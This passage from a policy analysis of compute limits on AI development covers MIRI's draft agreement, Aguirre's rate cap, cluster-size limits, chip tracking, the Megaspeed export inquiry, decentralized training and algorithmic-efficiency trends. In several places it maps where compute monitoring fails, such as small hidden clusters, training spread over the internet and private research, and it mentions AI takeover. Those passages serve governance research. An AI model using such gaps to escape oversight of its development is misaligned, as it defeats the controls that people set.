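A legislator could instead limit total computation and speed separately. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which studies how compute caps might slow the discovery of better AI methods, distinguishes a cap on total operations over a period from a cap on hardware capacity. A hardware cap of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, for example, would let someone own and use five H100s. Aguirre's rate cap resembles a hardware cap. It doesn't limit the total, so a system running at 10^20 FLOP/s could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year indefinitely. A metered licence for a fixed number of FLOP is closer to a cap on total operations, and by itself it would not stop someone from using the whole allowance in an hour.

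If a law had limited each agent in the Navier–Stokes run to ten tokens a second, the same 10,000 agents would have needed about 15 days to write as much, which would have given supervisors more time to step in. But OpenAI could have finished in 88 hours under that limit by using 41,000 agents, if the work could be divided among that many. If the law had instead limited the run to 1,000 agents but not their speed, the job would have taken about 37 days at the original speed, or less on faster chips.

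A limit on total compute, by contrast, would have let the agents work as fast and in as great a number as before until the budget ran out. With 10^11 active weights, their output took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A budget of 10^22 FLOP a month would have run out after about a day and a half, and the team would have had to wait for two more monthly allowances to finish.

A single cap in FLOP/s lets the company trade off model size, speed and number of agents. It could switch to a model with a tenth of the active weights and run ten times as many agents. That flexibility is useful if the concern is the total amount of AI work per second, but it may work against the law's purpose if the concern is a huge number of agents that nobody can follow. Separate limits would be more precise, but someone would have to count the agents, which is hard because a single program can start, stop or merge them within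 seconds.

### Why MIRI leaves inference free

Scher and colleagues set no limit on how fast people may run the models that exist when their agreement starts. The agreement lets its technical body restrict chip speeds, but only to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training or other banned work. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can make a cluster useless for training models while still letting it run them. Koopmanschap and Barten find limits on FLOP rates or precision in only two of the eight proposals they compare. They list none for Aguirre's plan, although a speed limit is one of its main features.

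The exemption for inference depends on the judgment of Scher and colleagues that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. The exemption also gives countries a reason to join, because members can keep using their chips.

These caps would also be hard to monitor. An inspector can tell fairly easily whether a cluster is training a new model, but would find it much harder to show that an existing model is not doing dangerous research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that controls on inference would have to reach far smaller clusters, since a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 to train.

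Barnett, who also worked on the agreement, would start monitoring inference once a "catastrophically dangerous" model existed, even if its developer had not released it. His definition covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a system that could, or be modified to do either. Inspectors would then look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would also watch for anyone copying the weights out of the company. Deleting the model would not be enough, since nobody knows how to prove that no copy survives.

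Monitoring could also become necessary if extra computation at run time made existing models dangerous. Barnett notes, however, that a run large enough to do this might need clusters that inspectors already watch. He thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running a dangerous model if its weights became public.

A rate cap like Aguirre's would not solve this problem for MIRI, because what a model does would matter more than how fast it runs. Barnett reports that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. They can therefore fit on 16 H100s, where a dangerous model could run at less than a thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

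The Navier–Stokes run makes MIRI's judgment about existing models harder to rely on. It showed that agents can do original research at the highest level mostly through inference, although OpenAI also updated the model during the run. AI research may be harder to automate than mathematics, because new training methods have to be tested in experiments, which MIRI's agreement would restrict, whereas a computer can check a proof. But if a model that could automate AI research already existed when the agreement began, inspectors would have to monitor inference from the first day.

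## Limits on the size of chip clusters

Inspectors can monitor training or inference only at sites they know about. A limit on cluster size determines which sites they must know about, and so makes a training cap enforceable. Inspectors can count chips, but nobody can measure total FLOP from outside a building. If unsupervised clusters are small enough, a secret run above the cap would take years.

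### The arithmetic of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. At 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the exact figure they use for 16-bit numbers, the largest unsupervised cluster would take this long to reach MIRI's two main thresholds:

16 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or 7.3 days

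10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

So people could reach the level where monitoring starts within about a week, but would need two years to reach the ban.

These times assume the chips run at full speed. Scher and colleagues get the same figures by assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double a chip's speed. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the cluster would need 18 days for 10^22 FLOP and five years for 10^24.

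The limit on cluster size does less to enforce MIRI's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s reach that total in 73 days at full speed, or in about six months at 40% utilisation. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could afford to break the ban on unsupervised hardware.

The same calculation for the other plans shows how well each plan's hardware threshold fits its training thresholds. The times assume a cluster just below the size at which duties begin, running at full speed.

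| Plan | Cluster size where duties begin | Time to lower training threshold | Time to training ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 16 H100s | 7 days (10^22 FLOP) | 2 years (10^24 FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path* | about 100 H100s | 3 years (10^25 FLOP) | 317 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| Aguirre | about 1,000 H100s | 4 months (10^25 FLOP) | 32 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | about 100,000 H100s | 28 hours (10^25 FLOP) | – |

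A high training cap can work with a loose cluster limit. Aguirre can exempt clusters sixty times as large as those MIRI exempts and still have a much bigger margin between the training runs those clusters could do and the runs he bans. Al Ramiah and colleagues give figures that are inconsistent with each other, but only as examples.

MIRI's low compute cap requires a low limit on cluster size, and the limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Scher and colleagues expect even this limit to be hard to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find, but they think it might have to be lowered to eight.

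### Faster chips

A limit of "16 chips" would go out of date quickly. If a new chip were ten times as fast as an H100, 16 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days instead of two years.

Scher and colleagues avoid this by basing the limit on the chips' total speed. A chip ten times as fast as an H100 counts as ten H100s, so an owner could have only one without supervision. A single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips would be well over the limit. An unsupervised cluster would therefore still need two years to reach the banned amount of training compute whatever chips it used, at least for a given number format.

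Shorter numbers are the exception. The cluster limit weights speed by number length, so a cluster at the limit could do four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16. But MIRI's training cap counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If developers learned to train well at 4 bits, a cluster at the limit could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months.

Better chips also make the limit harder to enforce. As the price of a given speed falls, more people can afford a cluster close to the limit, and more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a large cluster easier to hide. For these reasons, MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better AI chips.

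### From the factory to the monitored site

The MIRI draft has the most detailed plan for enforcing a cluster limit. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory whose chips they could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

Members of the agreement could normally sell chips to each other, but not to anyone outside it. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

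Chips already in use would take more work. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Governments would start the search with compulsory reporting and check the reports against several years of sales records. They would also protect whistleblowers and interview people who build and maintain data centres.

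An appendix to the draft has a different timetable. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline. The slower schedule looks more realistic. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because a small number of very large sites hold most of the world's AI chips.

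Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. The owner of a small cluster would have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers do now. Governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity in return. Barnett would start earlier, by discouraging direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent cloud computing instead, leaving fewer scattered chips to collect later.

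Once the chips are in a known place, inspectors have to find out what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues list several ways to do this, including cameras, people on site, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The operator would also declare the work its chips had done, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

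Inspectors with this much access would have a good chance of noticing a large forbidden run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding one from them to taking off from an airport without air-traffic control noticing. The harder problem may be getting rival governments to trust the result. Barnett points out that a government that merely suspects a rival can defeat the monitoring may demand full access to everything the chips run, or insist on turning them off.

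### Controls built into the chips

Permanent inspections are expensive and intrusive, so most of the plans would eventually build some of the controls into the chips. Two of the main proposals, both of which Aguirre wants for his rate cap, are metered licences that a chip needs to keep running and lists of the chips it may connect to.

A list of permitted connections would let a company keep thousands of chips in one building to serve customers but prevent it from joining them into one large training cluster.

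Another proposal is a location check, in which a chip proves where it is. Barnett wants the next generation of AI chips to have a check that nobody can turn off, so that a chip that cannot prove its location will not work.

Koopmanschap and Barten find limits on connections in five of the eight proposals they compare, some form of kill switch in four, and licences built into a chip's firmware (its basic control software) in three.

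None of these controls was ready in 2026 for an agreement between countries that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that developing controls able to withstand a capable government's secret attempts to break them would take two to five years. Weaker versions might take only months. They saw so little progress in the following year that they counted the same two to five years from late 2025, so the stronger controls would be ready in 2027 at the earliest. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that mechanisms to tell training from inference still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

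Once developed, the controls would also take time to deploy. The 2024 estimate allows about four years to get secure new chips into use. Scher and colleagues think that governments could modify existing chips in one or two years, but only if they already know where the chips are. Software updates could add some location tracking sooner, but they depend on the owner's cooperation and would not be secure against a government.

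This is a problem for Aguirre's proposal, whose early steps include American rules requiring such controls within about a year. A weak version of these controls might be enough for companies that want to obey the law, but it would not reassure China or the United States that the other was complying. Until stronger versions exist, a cluster limit depends on inspectors.

### Which part fails first

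Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip into a monitored site, and finding undeclared existing chips. They then consider how each task changes as dangerous systems require less compute and smaller sites begin to matter.

According to the paper, monitoring known sites should still work at a lower threshold because inspectors check each chip in its place, though it gets more expensive as the number of relevant sites grows. Tracking new chips also still works, because it starts at the factory however few chips a violation needs. Losing a few chips in transit would matter more at a low threshold, but the paper finds no particular size at which tracking stops working.

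Finding undeclared sites is the first task to fail. A very large data centre has obvious cooling equipment and uses as much power as a town. As sites get smaller, they look more like ordinary buildings, there are more buildings to check, and fewer people know about each site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most sites of around 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but the chance of finding a site falls sharply below that size. If someone is trying to hide them, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s may go unnoticed.

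A search that reliably finds sites with 10,000 H100s gives Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP fairly good protection and MIRI's cap of 10^24 almost none. At full speed, a site of that size would need more than three years to reach Aguirre's cap but only 28 hours to reach MIRI's. Aguirre's cap is not completely safe either, since a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could reach it in about four months. Still, MIRI's extra caution about what counts as dangerous makes its cap harder to enforce, because inspectors have to find clusters hundreds of times smaller.

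Koopmanschap and Barten also give figures for the chips whose owners are unknown, based on data from Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace many of these chips, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The large data centres that Epoch AI had identified from public sources held just 15% of the total, though Epoch AI had looked only for the biggest sites.

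Even if a million chips have no known owner, most may be in ordinary use rather than hidden, at companies that have never had a reason to report them. Compulsory reporting would reveal many of these. New production would not make the rest harmless by reducing their share of the world's total, because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored.

The analysis warrants caution because the figure of 10,000 H100s rests on one open study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Scher and colleagues independently think that agencies could find sites of about that size, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The optimistic findings are also partly assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten treat MIRI's monitoring of known sites as technically sufficient, partly because, as a drastic last resort, an inspector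 can have a known site switched off and governments can halt production at a known factory, but no such last resort exists for a site that nobody has found.

Finding undeclared chips is the task likely to fail first, but the plans cover it least. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither Aguirre's plan nor the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes any method for it. Aguirre's higher cap makes this omission less serious at first, but the omission becomes more serious as developers find ways to build AI with less compute.

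### The Megaspeed inquiry

Governments already try to track some AI chips, because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. These chips may be missing from the sales records an agreement would rely on.

In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that they were investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). US officials suspect Megaspeed of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful technology to China. The departments referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but had not announced finding any.

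The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. Federal agents also visited Megaspeed in Singapore, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings on the chips. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Nvidia also told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 too low.

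That November, Nvidia said its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia told the US government it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

None of this proves that any chips reached China, since chips imported into Malaysia may have stayed there and a wrong count doesn't mean that chips are missing. But errors this large would matter a great deal under a compute cap. Even if a GB300 were no faster than an H100, 17,544 of them would make a cluster over a thousand times larger than MIRI would allow without supervision, and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 16 hours. Fifty thousand H100s could reach Aguirre's cap in under eight months.

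The Megaspeed case tests tracking that relies on sales records and the seller's own checks, with government visits when something looks wrong. MIRI's system would be stricter, because inspectors would have serial numbers and a right to approve each transfer beforehand. It would also have to work much faster, since MIRI's timetable puts sites of this size under monitoring in the first ten days, and the Megaspeed inquiry was still open about two years after it began. The United States has since announced tougher controls on AI chips, according to The Express Tribune.

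### Training spread over many sites

Working alone, a cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the compute threshold in MIRI's proposed ban. But if many small clusters can train a model together, each can stay below the limit on cluster size while their combined size goes far above it.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that training needs such fast connections that developers have traditionally put all the chips in a single data centre, which is easy to find. Newer methods need much less communication. Large companies can use them to link several of their own data centres, which inspectors would already know about. A cluster limit is harder to enforce when training runs over the ordinary internet on computers that belong to many people.

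Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest decentralized training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. The compute used in these projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

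The technical problems look solvable, so the obstacle is gathering enough chips. Epoch AI compares two earlier networks. Folding@home, where volunteers lent their computers for protein research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the amount used to train GPT-4. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

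From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. These networks also waste some of their compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as training an equally good model in one place.

The training runs that Epoch AI describes fall short of the frontier, which is reassuring for Aguirre's cap for now, though a network on the scale of Bitcoin would exceed it threefold. MIRI's cap is below the frontier, and those runs were already 6 to 60 times the level at which MIRI would require monitoring. The largest active network Epoch AI found ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s and would take about 13 days to reach the level MIRI would ban.

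These are open projects that recruit participants in public, so a government could identify them and order them to stop. The MIRI draft would clearly cover them, because it treats machines that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. A private group that did not advertise would be harder to detect. The draft would therefore also restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities, but Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing such research.

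MIRI also proposes a limit on memory. Its draft requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the chips are slow. In most training over the internet so far, every site holds a full copy of the model, and training a model takes more memory than running it. A memory limit therefore restricts the size of model that unmonitored sites can train together, however many take part. The limit would be less effective if methods that do not need a full copy at each site became common.

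Barnett says only that a memory limit might be sufficient. If it is not, he suggests lowering the maximum size of cluster that people may run unsupervised, which would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive. Inspectors would also have to look for even smaller sites, which they are least likely to find.

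## How better algorithms weaken a training cap

Small clusters become more useful every year. Developers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, so they need less compute to reach the same level of ability. Because a training cap limits only FLOP, the best model it allows keeps getting better even if the cap stays the same.

Researchers express the gain as effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the improvement in efficiency since a reference date. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, then after t years a cap of C allows:

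effective compute = C × g^t

A run at the cap will eventually match a larger run, L, that someone made with the methods of the reference date. The time this takes is:

t = log(L ÷ C) ÷ log g

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP allows. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer who stays within the cap could match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years (log 500 ÷ log 3). To keep the cap as strict as it was at the start, a regulator would have to divide it by the same factor every year.

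| Efficiency gain per year | A 10^24 run matches Grok 4 after | Equally strict cap after 1 year (FLOP) | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 10^23 | 10^22 | 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, the cap would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP within two years, which 16 H100s can reach in a week. If it improved sixtyfold a year, a single H100 could reach the third year's cap in under an hour and a half.

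Aguirre's cap has the same problem. He proposed 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, 21 months ago. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of that size can now achieve what would have taken about 7 × 10^27 FLOP then. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the figure is about 6 × 10^28. His assumption that 10^27 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence is now less safe, and no country has adopted the cap yet.

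### Where the estimates come from

The figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss depends on its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially from year to year, so a later model counts as having more weights and more text than it really had. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the combined growth of the two factors gives the growth in effective compute.

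*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a formula fitted to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In that fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

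The estimate covers only pretraining and stops before the first reasoning models. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the estimate's lead author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is false. One critic has argued that correcting for it could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

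The rate appears much faster for recent models. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used Epoch AI's compute figures and an index that averages ten tests. For each score on the index, Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute that had produced a model that good fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither summary is very reliable. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

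Scher also compared two models that Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 60-fold a year, a tenfold reduction should take about seven months.

A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers may increasingly train their models to do well on the tests, and newer models get part of their score by reasoning for longer at run time, which uses compute that the training total doesn't include.

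As another rough check, two of the small models discussed earlier can be compared. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, released in February 2026, probably took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, yet it scored higher on Epoch AI's index than gpt-oss-120b, which was released six months earlier and took about 5 × 10^24. A fivefold reduction in training compute over six months would be 25-fold over a year, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

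Ho now puts the rate at around tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Other estimates are lower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, finds only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. At that rate, it would take 13 years before a 10^24 run could match Grok 4.

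These figures differ so much partly because Gundlach's leaves out gains from better data, while Scher's includes them, along with gains from post-training and distillation. A law that used Aguirre's accounting would cancel some of the gain that Scher measures, because it would count the teacher model's compute towards the student model's total.

Scher also distinguishes catching up from advancing the frontier. A level of ability is easier to reach once somebody else has reached it, because the first model can supply training data and shows that the goal is possible. Scher's figures measure only catching up. They are suited to estimating how soon a capped developer could match Grok 4, but they probably overstate how soon that developer could build something better than every existing model, which is the danger that both MIRI and Aguirre most want to prevent.

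### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the calculations so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it fails for the most important methods.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To look for the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements, such as a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights). Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold. They estimated that the improvements they could not test, such as better datasets, contributed a further factor of less than ten, which makes the total less than a hundredfold.

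They then trained models of several sizes and compared the LSTM, the usual network design for language before 2017, with the Transformer, which has since replaced it. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest loss, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. If the trend continued up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the move to Transformers alone would give a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of data adds a factor of 3.7, which also varies with scale. With the smaller improvements, the total is about 3,360-fold.

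Some of what looks like progress in methods may come from using more compute. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over this period, and each increase made the Transformer's advantage larger, even without new inventions. A cap would stop that growth, and the remaining gains at a fixed amount of compute could be much smaller than threefold a year.

A cap might also prevent discoveries. Some methods look unpromising in small experiments and work well only in large ones, so researchers who could not run large experiments might never learn that these methods work. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in algorithms.

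This helps the case for a cap, but less than it first appears. In these experiments, "small" means roughly 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, about a hundred million times less than MIRI's cap. The large gains appear at around 10^22 FLOP, which is still well below the cap. A developer under MIRI's cap would therefore keep the full benefit of the Transformer and lose only future methods that need more than 10^24 FLOP to be useful. A cap that took away the existing gains would have to be far lower than anyone proposes.

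The large figures also depend on a long extrapolation. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the trend lines extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Ho also thinks most recent progress comes from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. AI systems have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than methods that need scale do.

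Evidence from full-sized models is mixed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected test scores for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the best score developers could get from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, the limits estimated from earlier models still fitted later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the best score for the same compute kept rising. A cap might therefore limit some abilities quite well while others kept improving.

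Developers might also adapt to a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to do such runs. If a law kept compute fixed for years, they would have a reason to look for methods that work better in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past rates of progress at small scale would then be a poor guide to what a capped industry could achieve.

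### The research itself needs little compute

A cap could still slow progress if inventing better methods took a lot of computation. Peter Barnett of MIRI examined this in a July 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to work out the total compute of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

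The table gives some of his figures and how long the same experiments would take on 16 H100s at full speed. Tensor parallelism splits a model across many chips, and FlashAttention speeds up the attention calculation. The better balance between model size and data comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens at once.

| Innovation | Year | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
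|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 | 42 minutes |
| Tensor parallelism | 2019 | 7 × 10^22 | 64 | 51 days |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 11 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | unknown | 11 weeks |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | unknown | 9 months |

The Transformer, the most important innovation on the list, needed less computing power to develop than one modern chip provides. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP to develop, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and a developer can check them without training a whole model. Several of these still needed many chips at once.

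Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have made under a cap on total operations or on hardware. Even a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 GPUs. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His catalogue also shows that the caps in the main proposals would interfere little with algorithmic research. None of the 36 innovations needed as much as 10^24 FLOP, even with all its experiments added together, so MIRI's training cap would have allowed them all. Only 12 needed more than 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring starts. Barnett found hardware figures for 23 innovations, and 15 of those could have been developed on 16 H100s, outside any monitored facility. A training cap is also weaker than the limits in his study,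 because it restricts each run separately and lets a company do as many smaller runs as it likes.

The study may understate how much compute research takes. It counts only published experiments and leaves out failed ideas, secret work inside companies and later tests at larger scale. But the researchers in the study weren't trying to save compute, and researchers under a cap could stop weak experiments sooner or run fewer chips for longer.

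The compute used to develop innovations has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year for those that need a significant amount. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical one will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might begin to slow research. The study does not cover post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress, usually with smaller experiments.

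### Lowering the cap

The simplest response is to lower the cap as methods improve, as both MIRI and Aguirre intend. If a regulator could measure g exactly, developers with the best methods would lose little under a falling cap, because they could make equally good models with less compute each year. Developers with worse methods would lose ground, because the cap would be set as if they were as efficient as the leaders.

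Each reduction in the cap gains only limited time. Cutting the cap to a tenth delays the point at which a capped training run matches Grok 4 by 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, by one year if it improves tenfold, and by less than seven months if it improves sixtyfold. If a regulator assumed threefold improvement but the actual rate was tenfold, it would divide the cap by 27 over three years when it should have divided it by 1,000.

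The cluster limit would also have to fall, to sizes that inspectors are unlikely to find. Eventually, ordinary equipment could reach the necessary cap. One H100 running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. That much compute could match Grok 4 after ten years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, less than five years of tenfold gains, or less than three years of sixtyfold gains. These are extrapolations, and progress may well slow before then, but nobody has found a point at which it must.

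### Restricting research

MIRI proposes slowing algorithmic progress. Article VIII of its draft agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient. This could achieve far more than lowering the cap. If restrictions cut the rate of improvement from tenfold to 1.5-fold a year, a 10^24 FLOP training run would match Grok 4 in about 15 years instead of 2.7.

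Barnett thinks some such restrictions would probably be necessary for governments to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would aim them narrowly at general capabilities, so people could still benefit from AI that is not catastrophically dangerous. Enforcement could include a register of AI researchers and regular interviews about their work.

The plan would be easier to evade than a limit on chips. Researchers could move to a country that does not cooperate. A government could run a secret programme, and even a government without one might refuse to let rivals inspect its classified research. According to Barnett, though, few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if the best of them disappeared into secret work.

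His study of innovations shows why inspecting chips would not be enough. MIRI's list of approved algorithms could keep new methods out of monitored runs, but inspectors would still have missed the experiments behind two-thirds of the innovations in his catalogue. People could develop a method in private on a few chips and save it for an illegal run or until the agreement collapsed.

### Limiting the compute for research

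Another approach is to limit the computation that companies spend on making AI better, while leaving them free to use their chips for other purposes. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that a temporary pause could require companies to spend all their compute on inference. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a milder version that would cap "capabilities" research at 15% of a company's compute.

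They define this research broadly to include experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI that helps with these tasks. Work that improves both safety and capability also counts. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap, most of the compute freed from capabilities research would go to serving customers and some to safety research.

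Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean admit that it is hard to define which research improves capability. A company could also mislabel its work or run it on somebody else's chips. In their fuller version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean say that the basic procedure could not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to around 6%.

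They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

Capping the share of compute that a company uses for research delays progress only briefly, because the company's total compute keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a world in which a company's compute doubles every six months and research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. By a rough calculation under those assumptions, cutting research from 64% to 15% of the total would make it about half as fast, but after about 13 months the company would be using as much compute for research as before the cut. To hold research at a fixed level, a cap on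 its share of compute therefore has to keep falling, as a cap on training does.

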